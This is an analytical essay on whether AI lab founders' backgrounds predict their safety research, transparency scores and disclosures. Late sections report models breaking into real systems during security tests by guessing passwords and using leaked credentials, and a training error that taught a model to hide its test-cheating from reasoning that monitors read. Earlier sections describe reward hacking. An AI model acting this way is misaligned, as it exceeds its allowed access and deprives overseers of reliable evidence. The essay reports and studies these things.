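In June 2016 OpenAI published four technical goals: measure its progress, build a household robot, create an agent that understands ordinary language, and master many games with a single agent. None of these was safety research. OpenAI Gym, the lab's public collection of test problems, included a few safety tasks, but according to *AI Safety Gridworlds* they all involved balancing a pole on a cart.

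Most of the lab's safety work came from people it hired after the announcement. Dario Amodei joined from Google in the summer of 2016, Clark joined the same year, and Christiano followed in 2017.

### Anthropic in 2021

Published counts of Anthropic's founders run from two to eleven. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, names only Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) lists the siblings and nine colleagues, most of whom left OpenAI between December 2020 and January 2021. It omits Chris Olah and Jared Kaplan, whom Anthropic counts as founders, so at least 13 people from OpenAI had joined the company by mid-2021.

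Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) identifies seven founders, who together control the founders' special voting share. The status of Ben Mann, an engineer who helped develop OpenAI's language model GPT-3, is disputed. A footnote says that he has been with the company since its founding and is "often referred to as a co-founder", but he has no say over the founders' share. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) describes the company's inconsistency about who counts as a co-founder. Dario Amodei spoke of seven co-founders in 2024, while an Anthropic announcement of October 2026 called Mann a co-founder, and a spokesperson later said the title was still fair. Seven is the better number for questions about control, but the larger group also matters for questions about early research, since it included people such as Amanda Askell,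 a philosopher by training.

Anthropic has seven co-founders, listed in Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (2026). Dario Amodei studied physics and switched to biology after his father's death, according to The Week's *Anthropic's multibillionaire founders* (2026). He then worked on machine learning at Baidu and Google, and at OpenAI he led safety research before becoming vice president for research. Kaplan was a physics professor at Johns Hopkins University who joined OpenAI in 2019, according to *Jared Kaplan* in the online directory LabIndex. McCandlish also trained as a physicist and led research at OpenAI from 2018 to 2020, according to NeuronFeed's *Sam McCandlish*. Tom Brown was the lead engineer on GPT-3, Clark was OpenAI's policy director, and Olah specialised in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Daniela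 Amodei had managed people and operations before she became OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy.

Anthropic introduced itself in May 2021 with the announcement *Anthropic raises $124 million to build more reliable, general AI systems* (Anthropic, 2021). The company said it aimed to make large models more reliable and easier to interpret, and to build human feedback more tightly into how people develop and use them. Tallinn, who had invested in DeepMind a decade earlier, led the funding round. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and major donor to effective altruist causes, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

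### xAI, Meta's lab and DeepSeek

Musk launched xAI in July 2023 with 11 other men, nearly all of them researchers and engineers from DeepMind, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Tesla and the University of Toronto. The company's stated purpose was to understand the true nature of the universe. On safety, Musk argued that a maximally curious AI would want to preserve humanity because people are more interesting than a world without them. This was a conjecture, and the company published no research programme to test it. The launch page named one safety specialist, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser rather than a founder.

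Facebook, as Meta was then called, opened its AI laboratory in December 2013. Zuckerberg recruited Yann LeCun, a New York University professor and one of the inventors of modern neural networks, to run it. LeCun announced a long-term goal of major advances in AI and listed no dangers. In a 2019 essay, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate, that evolution gave people this drive, and that engineers have no reason to build it into machines.

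DeepSeek has the shortest list of founders. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, trained as an engineer and made his career in investment. In a 2023 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, he attributed the move into general AI mainly to curiosity and did not give risk similar emphasis.

### The founders by occupation

The table applies the coding rule only to founders, so it omits OpenAI's advisers and outside donors. For Meta, it includes only Zuckerberg and LeCun, because the lab grew out of an existing company and has no agreed list of founders. Some people appear twice.

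| Main earlier work | DeepMind (3 people) | OpenAI (11) | Anthropic (7) | xAI (12) | Meta's lab (2) | DeepSeek (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researcher | 1 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Engineer | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Entrepreneur or investor | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corporate executive | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy or security official | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ethicist or social scientist | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
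| Safety specialist | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ties to effective altruism (not an occupation) | unclear | unclear | at least 2 | unclear | unclear | unclear |
| Main source | Founders' public biographies | OpenAI | Lichtenberg; AI Business | xAI's launch page, 2023 | LeCun's announcement, 2013 | Griessel |

The entries under "other" are Hassabis's neuroscience, Suleyman's activism, Kaplan's physics and Clark's journalism. The Amodeis are the two people with ties to effective altruism. Dario was an early signer of a giving pledge that effective altruists promote, and Daniela is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded a large grant-maker close to the movement. She said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism".

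The row for safety specialists depends most on judgment. It includes Dario Amodei because he had led a safety team, and Olah because he had spent years on interpretability and gave safety as a reason for it. If interpretability counts as ordinary machine-learning research, only Dario Amodei remains. A broader definition would add Clark for his work on misuse and Daniela Amodei for her last job title at OpenAI. The share of safety specialists among Anthropic's founders could therefore range from 14% to 57%. Legg comes close to qualifying because he had written about the danger before he founded a company, but his main work was on measuring intelligence.

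### What the early safety work proposed

Most of the technical agenda goes back to a paper that six researchers published in June 2016, when none of the Anthropic founders among them had yet worked at OpenAI. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from poor design. Amodei, Olah and Dan Mané were at Google, Christiano was at Berkeley, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford, and John Schulman at OpenAI. They described five problems:

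- avoiding side effects, or damage to things the designer forgot to mention
- avoiding reward hacking, where the system finds a loophole in its scoring
- scalable supervision, or training a system when checking its work is too expensive to do often
- safe exploration, or trying new things without disaster
- distributional shift, or coping with conditions unlike those in training

Their running example was a cleaning robot. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses such a robot to illustrate safe exploration. The robot must not push its mop into an electrical outlet while testing faster ways to mop.

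A robot can cause harmful side effects when its score doesn't account for them. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for carrying a box across a room and loses 1 point for every step. The direct route takes 4 steps but knocks over a vase, and the detour takes 6. The direct route scores 6 and the detour 4, so the robot breaks the vase. If the designer adds a penalty of 5 for breaking the vase, the direct route scores only 1 and the robot takes the detour.

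But a real house contains thousands of things that the robot should leave alone, and *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) points out that nobody is likely to be able to write a penalty for each. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered penalising change in general. If the robot loses points for any difference from how the room looked at the start, however, it has a reason to stop people from moving the chairs. The designer can avoid this by comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but still has to decide which differences matter and how much. Amodei and colleagues offered several ideas of this sort and solved none of the problems, but they turned a philosophical worry into experiments that an ordinary machine-learning group could run.

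A year later OpenAI and DeepMind made progress on supervision. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike, Brown, Martic, Legg and Amodei trained a system without writing a score for it at all. A person watched pairs of short video clips of the system's behaviour and chose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learned to assign points that would predict these choices:

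probability that the person prefers clip A = e^(points for A) / (e^(points for A) + e^(points for B))

If the reward model gives clip A 2 points and clip B 1 point, it predicts that the person will choose A about 73% of the time. If the person chooses B, the model adjusts its points. The system practises whatever earns the most points. With about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to write a scoring rule for by hand. The method can also teach the wrong behaviour. A simulated hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

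Misuse entered the agenda with *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report by 26 people from universities, policy institutes and OpenAI, including Clark and Dario Amodei. They expected AI to make attacks cheaper, more precise and harder to trace, and to make new kinds of attack possible. Their examples included automated phishing emails, drone swarms and fake videos of politicians. They also suggested that researchers should sometimes assess the risks of a result before publishing it, which conflicted with OpenAI's 2015 promise to encourage publication. A year later, OpenAI followed the suggestion and held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months over fears of misuse.

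In April 2018, OpenAI turned these concerns into promises in its Charter. Dario Amodei wrote most of it, according to Time. OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power", and warned that it would publish less because of safety and security concerns. In the most unusual clause, it promised to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did. The Charter left OpenAI to judge whether a project met those conditions.

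Anthropic published its own full statement only in March 2023, six days before it released Claude to the public. By then its founders had two years of results and a product to explain, so the statement is weaker evidence of what they believed in 2021 than that year's announcement. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) starts from scaling laws, which Kaplan, McCandlish and others had measured at OpenAI. They found that a language model's error falls predictably, by about 5% each time the model doubles in size. Anthropic argued that if nothing interrupts that trend, more computing power alone will produce far more capable systems, perhaps within a decade.

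The company derived two dangers from this. People may be unable to control systems more capable than themselves, much as a chess novice cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves, and rapid progress may disrupt economies and set off races in which companies or countries use AI they cannot trust. Anthropic did not claim to know how hard the control problem is. It described an optimistic case in which existing methods are almost enough, an intermediate case that needs much more research, and a pessimistic case in which the problem has no solution and Anthropic's job would be to raise the alarm. It also argued that safety researchers need to work on the most capable models, because some dangers appear only there. This last claim is the most contested, because it gives a safety company a reason to build the systems it considers dangerous.

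### What moved when the Anthropic founders left

If a lab's agenda depends on its people, those who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2020 and 2021 should have taken part of its research with them and left a gap behind. The record fits the first half of this prediction well. Anthropic's 2021 announcement listed the team's earlier work, including *Concrete Problems*, human preferences, scaling laws and Olah's research on circuits, the small groups of artificial neurons that perform a recognisable task. A year later, when it raised another $580 million, Anthropic reported that it had continued two lines of work from OpenAI: it had begun to reverse-engineer small language models and had trained larger ones to be "helpful and harmless". The "scaling supervision" in *Core views* is recognisably the supervision problem that *Concrete Problems* described in 2016.

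The departures slowed OpenAI's interpretability research more than its work on human feedback. The lab's next widely noticed interpretability project, which used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2, came out in May 2023, more than two years after Olah left. Work on human feedback continued, although Christiano left at about the same time as the Anthropic group. Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper, arrived from DeepMind in early 2021, and a year later OpenAI used the method to make GPT-3 follow instructions. ChatGPT came from the same line of work. Human feedback improved a product that OpenAI was selling and interpretability did not, which probably explains why the work on human feedback recovered faster.

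Less of OpenAI's work on misuse than of its technical work carried over to Anthropic. Two Anthropic founders, Clark and Dario Amodei, had helped write the 2018 report before leaving OpenAI, but Anthropic's 2021 announcement mentions neither the report nor misuse. *Core views* discusses intentional misuse mainly as a problem for the optimistic case, in which AI turns out to be easy to control. The 2021 announcement was addressed to investors and was not a full research plan, and Anthropic was testing its models for harmful answers by 2022. Still, misuse was not among the company's first stated aims, even though it employed a policy director.

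The people who left OpenAI and those who stayed were mainly machine-learning researchers and engineers, so occupation cannot explain why Schulman, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, stayed when Amodei and Olah left. Fan and Nguyen record that he remained until August 2024, when he too joined Anthropic.

Accounts of the split give other reasons. *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021) traced it to disputes over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Dario Amodei rejected this version in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman. He said the cause was neither the Microsoft deal nor commercialisation in itself, noting that he had helped sell GPT-3, and described a disagreement about how to develop AI with enough care and whether to trust the leadership. He has an interest in that account, because Anthropic later took billions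 from large technology companies too. In either version, the founders chose one another for their views as well as their skills, which is a clear example of the selection effect.

### Similar teams that chose different risks

OpenAI in 2015 and xAI in 2023 are the closest match in the table. Both founding teams were mostly researchers and engineers, neither included a safety specialist, and Musk helped to start both labs. Within six months of OpenAI's announcement, one of its founders had co-written *Concrete Problems*, and within two years the lab had published its work on human preferences. xAI launched with a conjecture about curiosity and an adviser. If founders' occupations determined a lab's first priorities, the two labs' priorities should have been much more alike.

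The same difficulty arises with individuals. LeCun and Bengio have nearly the same profession, and they shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for the same line of research. But LeCun regards losing control of AI as a remote worry, while Bengio and Hinton have come to treat it as urgent.

As coded in the table, the founders' backgrounds predict early work on loss of control only at Anthropic. DeepMind and OpenAI did such work too, so the prediction is right for four labs and wrong for two. Recoding Legg as a safety specialist would make the prediction right for DeepMind, but that would mean choosing the label after seeing the outcome. Founders' stated beliefs predict this work somewhat better. Legg, Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei had all written or spoken about the dangers of advanced AI before they started their labs, while LeCun and Liang had not made them a theme. The exception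 is xAI, where Musk's warnings did not lead to a comparable research programme.

Differences in available time could also explain why some labs studied control early and others did not. OpenAI sold nothing until 2020 and Anthropic had no public product for its first two years, whereas xAI released a chatbot four months after its launch. Perhaps any lab with several years free of product work would have used some of them to study control. But Meta's lab had a rich parent company and the freedom to do long-term research, and it still did not make control a priority under LeCun. This suggests that beliefs mattered more than spare time, though it is only one case, and Facebook's managers may have had their own reasons.

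Funding may have helped spread some of these beliefs. Tallinn backed both DeepMind and Anthropic, and a founder who wanted his support had a reason to take loss of control seriously. But labs with the same backer did not necessarily have the same priorities. Musk invested in DeepMind, gave OpenAI more than $44 million according to Fan and Nguyen, and then founded xAI, and the three labs began quite differently.

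Professional backgrounds seem to have shaped how the teams worked on safety more than which dangers they chose to address. Researchers who worried about AI ran experiments with robots, games and reward models. The misuse report, which made recommendations to governments, came from a group in which policy specialists were prominent. The physicists at Anthropic contributed the scaling laws, which describe how fast AI will improve and relate only indirectly to how it might go wrong.

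### Risks that no founding team took up

None of the six labs made present harms its first priority. *Concrete Problems* called privacy, fairness and the economic effects of AI important but focused on accidents. *Core views* treats toxicity and bias partly as early signs of what might go wrong in more powerful systems. The labs studied these harms later. DeepMind set up an ethics unit in 2017, with Suleyman among its leaders, and OpenAI measured gender, racial and religious bias in GPT-3 in its 2020 paper on the model. But no founding statement promised to protect groups such as lonely teenagers who confide in a chatbot or the low-paid workers who label training data.

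This matches the table, which shows that no founding team included an ethicist or social scientist. The table can't show whether their absence was the cause, because there is no lab with such a founder to compare, though Gebru and Torres would probably say it was. Bias in language models was also a less obvious subject in 2010 or 2015, when no lab had a chatbot in public use. That does not excuse xAI or DeepSeek, which both started after ChatGPT.

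The labs' own interests received equally little study. OpenAI's Charter promised to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders, and *Core views* concedes that working on AI may have biased Anthropic's view of how fast it will progress. In published notes on that essay, Matuschak objects that it does not discuss the incentives of Anthropic's founders, funders and staff, all of whom stand to gain from moving faster. The essay acknowledges that safety research could speed up the spread of dangerous technology and promises to weigh that risk, but it leaves the weighing to the people who would profit. Anthropic's answer to that problem was its corporate structure, which its founders, unlike those of most start-ups, treated as part of the safety plan from the beginning.

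## What the labs disclosed, as measured from outside

How much lab leaders told the public once they had a model to release is a harder test of their priorities than their founding statements, which record what they intended. OpenAI faced an early version of this test in February 2019.

### GPT-2 and the case for holding back

GPT-2 was a language model trained to predict the next word in text from about eight million web pages. OpenAI published a paper and a small version with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion. Its announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as writing misleading news stories, impersonating others online and mass-producing spam.

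The lab called this an experiment and released larger versions in stages, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the August version's 6.72.

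Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, was the most visible defender of the decision. He and both Amodeis, three of the announcement's seven signers, later co-founded Anthropic. But Sutskever and Alec Radford, who had led the work on the model, also signed it.

Other researchers objected at once. Anima Anandkumar, of Caltech and the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that OpenAI was keeping academics from studying the model while feeding sensational press coverage. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University considered GPT-2 an expected step in a long line of research and blamed the lab for the hysteria. Hugh Zhang argued in the online magazine The Gradient that wide access to GPT-2 would teach people to distrust machine-written text, just as knowing about Photoshop had taught them to distrust doctored photographs.

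The full model was also easy to copy. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, trained their own version with about $50,000 of computing and released it, so OpenAI's caution had delayed public access to such a model by six months at most.

OpenAI continued to limit what it released after the people who had argued for withholding left. It had offered GPT-3 only through its own online service, and in March 2023, more than two years after Clark and the Amodeis departed, its report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, training data and computing power. OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons. Sutskever told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly. By then secrecy also protected a valuable product, so its continuation is weak evidence of the founders' influence.

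With GPT-2, OpenAI shared less of the model than researchers were used to, but said more about its dangers. Any score for disclosure therefore depends on whether it counts sharing the model, discussing its dangers, or both.

### Late and missing system cards

In 2019, no one required AI labs to explain their releases. Most of the large American labs later promised to do so, in voluntary commitments made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Several then released major models without the promised documents.

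Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a six-page system card, which Google calls a model card, three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitment. OpenAI took about three weeks to publish a system card for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. It published none for GPT-4.1, saying the model was not one of its most advanced. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and took six weeks to publish a card. DeepSeek's original paper on its R1 model reported no safety tests, but the version *Nature* published eight months later did.

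Anthropic published a system card on release day for each of its main models that year, which fits the idea that having safety specialists among the founders leads to more disclosure. OpenAI had no such founder and released GPT-4.1 without a card, but it published cards on time for GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5, so its founders' backgrounds can't explain the omission.

### How the two indices work

Two groups of outsiders score the labs more systematically. Academics at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers the large general-purpose models on which companies build their products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each indicator on which a company disclosed enough. Of these indicators, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour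 and energy, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use. Only five concern the model's risks, and another five the safeguards trained into it.

Seven of the companies wrote their own transparency reports. The researchers collected information on the other six, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, with help from AI agents whose findings they checked by hand.

The other scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts on AI and its governance graded nine companies, using evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Experts graded only the domains they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged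 their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains, so governance and accountability, with four indicators, counts as much as information sharing, with ten.

The table shows both sets of results for the six labs. Transparency scores are out of 100. Safety grades use the American scale, from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

| Lab | Safety specialists among founders | Transparency, 2023 / 2024 / 2025 | Safety grade, 2024 / summer 2025 / winter 2025 | Safety grade and score, summer 2026 |
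|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 29% | 36 / 51 / 46 | C / C+ / C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 0% | 48 / 49 / 35 | D+ / C / C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind (Google for transparency) | 0% | 40 / 47 / 41 | D+ / C- / C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 0% | 54 / 60 / 31 | F / D / D | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | 0% | not scored / not scored / 14 | D- / D / D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | 0% | not scored / not scored / 32 | not graded / F / D | F (0.47) |

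The average transparency score across all companies fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the drop came from changes to the indicators, several of which became stricter, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Reduced disclosure also lowered the average. Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped sharing information they used to publish. For example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

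### Ranking the labs by their founders

Of the six labs, only Anthropic had safety specialists among its founders. The share of specialists therefore predicts which lab should score higher in only five of the 15 possible pairs, those that include Anthropic. Anthropic scored higher in all five, on both the 2025 transparency scores and the 2026 safety scores.

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Anthropic ranks first by founders' backgrounds, and the other five labs tie for second to sixth place, so each gets the average rank of 4. The correlation with either index is 0.65, but any index that put Anthropic first would give the same figure, and chance alone would put it first one time in six.

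IBM scored 95 for transparency, the highest score in the index's history. A financier formed the company in 1911 by merging makers of scales, time clocks and tabulating machines, so it had no AI safety specialists among its founders. Adding IBM to the six labs lowers the correlation between founders' safety backgrounds and transparency scores to 0.41. Writer, which sells AI tools to businesses, and AI21 Labs also beat Anthropic without such founders, scoring 72 and 66. With all 13 companies in the ranking, the correlation falls to 0.23. It can't be calculated without Anthropic, because no other company in the index had a safety specialist among its founders.

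Anthropic's scores are even harder to explain by founders' backgrounds. In 2023 it scored below Meta, OpenAI and Google, so a prediction based on those backgrounds would have been wrong in all three comparisons. A year later it had passed OpenAI and Google but not Meta, and by 2025 it led all three. Because its founders were the same people throughout, their occupations can't explain the two-year reversal on their own. Something else must also have changed, though the founders could have set a slow change in motion.

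Part of that change happened at the other labs. Anthropic gained 10 points between 2023 and 2025, while OpenAI lost 13 and Meta 23. In the 2025 edition, Anthropic disclosed everything OpenAI did except a data retention and deletion policy and a bug bounty programme. The two labs had 33 points in common, and Anthropic earned another 13 that OpenAI did not. The overlap might reflect habits that Anthropic's founders brought from OpenAI, but Amazon's and Google's disclosures were also very similar to each other, and those companies share no founders.

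If Legg counted as a safety specialist, a third of DeepMind's founders would qualify, and DeepMind would rank above Anthropic. Founders' backgrounds would then correctly predict eight of nine comparisons on transparency and seven of nine on safety. These results depend on one doubtful label, although they look like better evidence than five correct out of five.

### Customers, openness, size and effort

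A company's type of customer predicts its transparency better than its founders do. The four companies that Wan and colleagues class as focused on business customers (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68 points, compared with 29 for the other nine. A bank that builds a service on another company's model has to satisfy its auditors and can demand documents that an individual user never would. Amazon scored only 39, though, so business customers don't guarantee openness. Anthropic also earns much of its revenue from businesses, which could account for some of its lead over xAI and Meta.

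The five developers of open models, whose parameters anyone can download, averaged 50 points, and the eight others averaged about 35. Most of that gap is due to IBM, without which the open group's average falls to 39. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which also develop open models, disclosed little about the data behind them.

Company size explains little of the difference in scores. Google, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba are among the largest companies in the world and scored between 26 and 41, well below the much smaller Writer and AI21 Labs. Midjourney, a small maker of image generators, tied with xAI for the lowest score.

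Whether a company made the effort to prepare its own report matters more. The seven that did averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for the six that left the work to the researchers. Anthropic scored highest of those six, so it may have lost points simply by not preparing a report. But a company with more to show also has more reason to prepare one.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, and less on industry-wide incentives. Founders may therefore have influenced how much their companies disclosed. But companies with different customers also face different incentives, and the greater disclosure by business-focused companies suggests that the market partly shapes these choices.

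### What disclosure laws changed

In an interview with Fortune (2025), Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, blamed the labs' poor grades on a lack of regulation. Since then several governments have made some disclosure compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to publish a report with each new model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

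The EU's AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025. It also requires safety tests and incident reports for the most powerful models, but much of that information goes privately to regulators. New York and Illinois have passed their own laws.

These rules allow a rough test of whether outside pressure closes the gap between labs. The two latest safety indices came out one before and one after SB 53 took effect, and both grade information sharing separately. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic an A- for information sharing, Google DeepMind and xAI a C, and Meta a D-. By summer 2026, Anthropic had slipped to a B+, Google DeepMind had risen to a B- and Meta to a D+, while xAI had dropped to a D. In grade points, Anthropic's lead shrank from 1.7 to 0.6 over Google DeepMind and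 from 3.0 to 2.0 over Meta, but grew from 1.7 to 2.3 over xAI.

Google DeepMind and Meta therefore moved as the pressure explanation predicts, while Musk's xAI moved the other way under the same California law, SB 53. xAI had sued California in December 2025 over a separate law on training data, and in 2026, for the first time, it did not answer the institute's survey. A founder with enough votes can apparently decide to do no more than the law requires. The test is crude, since the experts graded only five months of conduct under SB 53 and many of the indicators reward steps that no law requires.

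The law isn't wholly independent of the labs either. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and the bill required its competitors to adopt practices that Anthropic already followed. Part of the founders' influence may therefore be on the law itself, and a comparison between labs would miss it.

Compulsory frameworks give outsiders something to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards its own framework called for. OpenAI denied the accusation and disputed the group's reading of the framework. A lab can avoid such accusations by promising less. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that four labs, including Anthropic, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

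### Whether the indices reward their authors' concerns

The Future of Life Institute's index reflects the institute's priorities, so a lab whose founders share its worries starts with an advantage. The institute has warned for a decade about losing control of AI, and existential safety makes up a sixth of a lab's overall score. A lab can also earn credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

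The institute also has personal ties to the labs. Its co-founders include Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, and Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015. The institute says it chose graders without conflicts of interest, and Musk's company received an F despite these ties.

Removing the contested domain is one way to test the objection, and it does not change the ranking. The letter grades for the other five domains average 2.8 for Anthropic, 2.3 for OpenAI, 2.1 for Google DeepMind, 1.3 for Meta, 0.5 for xAI and 0.3 for DeepSeek. Anthropic also leads on current harms alone, with a B-, but the institute acknowledges that this domain, which relies heavily on benchmark tests, probably understates harms such as self-harm and wrongful deaths.

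The transparency index is a better check because its makers care about different things, such as how developers pay data workers and how much water their computers use. It agrees with the safety index on 12 of the 15 pairs of labs. Two of the three disagreements involve DeepSeek, which beats Meta and xAI on transparency but trails both on safety. The academics give points for publishing technical detail, while the institute's experts mark DeepSeek down for having no safety framework. The academics also have industry ties. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finished scoring, and a colleague then reviewed his contributions.

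Circularity is a more serious problem than bias. A company scores higher in the safety index's governance domain if its legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. Anthropic's founders designed such a structure, so using the overall score to show that founders affect conduct partly counts that design as evidence of its own effect. The information-sharing grades don't have this problem, and Anthropic still ranks first on them.

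Neither index can measure what a company doesn't disclose. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't verify the labs' claims and often can't tell poor practice from poor transparency. Anthropic topped both rankings of the six labs despite years of secrecy about its trust agreement. A public scorecard also would not have revealed how little OpenAI's directors heard about ChatGPT before its launch.

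### How the labs reported bad news

A shared accident in 2026 allowed a more direct comparison. In May, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real systems during security tests run by the outside company Irregular. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the labs in late July and later confirmed that all the breaches had the same cause. The test systems had live internet access, which OpenAI blamed on a misunderstanding with Irregular.

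The labs disclosed the breaches separately over seven weeks, and Google was the last to do so. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed three break-ins on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had uncovered them. Google's Gemini model had been told to retrieve information from a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In one case the model guessed passwords until it got in, and in the other two it used login details from a public repository. It stopped once it detected that the companies were real.

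Anthropic's early disclosure fits its founders' background, but OpenAI and Meta, whose founders don't share that background, also disclosed before Google. SB 53 probably didn't require any of these companies to disclose publicly, because its definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, and companies report such incidents confidentially to a state office.

Less than a month later, Google voluntarily disclosed an embarrassing training mistake that no journalist had uncovered. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the safety work on its new model, and the accompanying *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) described the mistake. Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it to catch cheating, such as exploiting a loophole in a test. Google had meant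 to penalise the cheating itself, but the training also penalised the written reasoning.

Google measured the effect in a small training run that was "not part of any production model", according to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Mentions of cheating in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. Over the course of training, the share of cheats that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, which left researchers with less of the evidence they rely on.

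The report was also far longer than the six pages Google had published on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with more than 25 pages on loss of control alone. DeepMind's founders hadn't changed between the two reports, or between September, when Google waited for a newspaper before disclosing the break-ins, and October, when it disclosed the training error without waiting for one. But the break-ins had outside victims and could have led to lawsuits, whereas the training error harmed nobody and was useful to other researchers. Before joining Google, Dragan had also studied how machines learn what people want, as a professor at Berkeley. A lab can hire expertise its founders lacked, and the people who write its safety reports may affect disclosure more than its founders do.

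## Google and DeepMind: ethics bodies inside a parent company

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $600 million. One of DeepMind's founders had ranked AI as the greatest danger of the century. The founders wanted Google's money and computing power but did not want Google alone to control what they built. They asked for safeguards before they signed, and for the next seven years they tried to get stronger ones.

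### The ethics board of 2014

The New York Times reported in 2023 that the founders had set two conditions for DeepMind's sale to Google: nobody would use its technology for military purposes, and an independent board would oversee any artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do intellectual work at least as well as people can. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong discussion of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Suleyman was the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for such a board. He was also the founder who had worked in policy and mediation. Legg had written more than Suleyman about the danger of AGI, but his work had been on theory.

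*DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 article for *1843* magazine, gives the fullest account of the legal terms, drawing on 25 mostly anonymous sources. Before the sale, the two companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drafted. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that technology might exist. One source told Hodson that the contract had real legal force, and another said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement, and the companies kept the board members' names secret.

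The contract had a large gap even on this favourable account. It covered AGI, which did not yet exist, so it gave the board no obvious say over the products and research DeepMind was already supplying to Google. Somebody would also have to decide when a system counted as AGI, and Google would have billions of dollars at stake in that decision.

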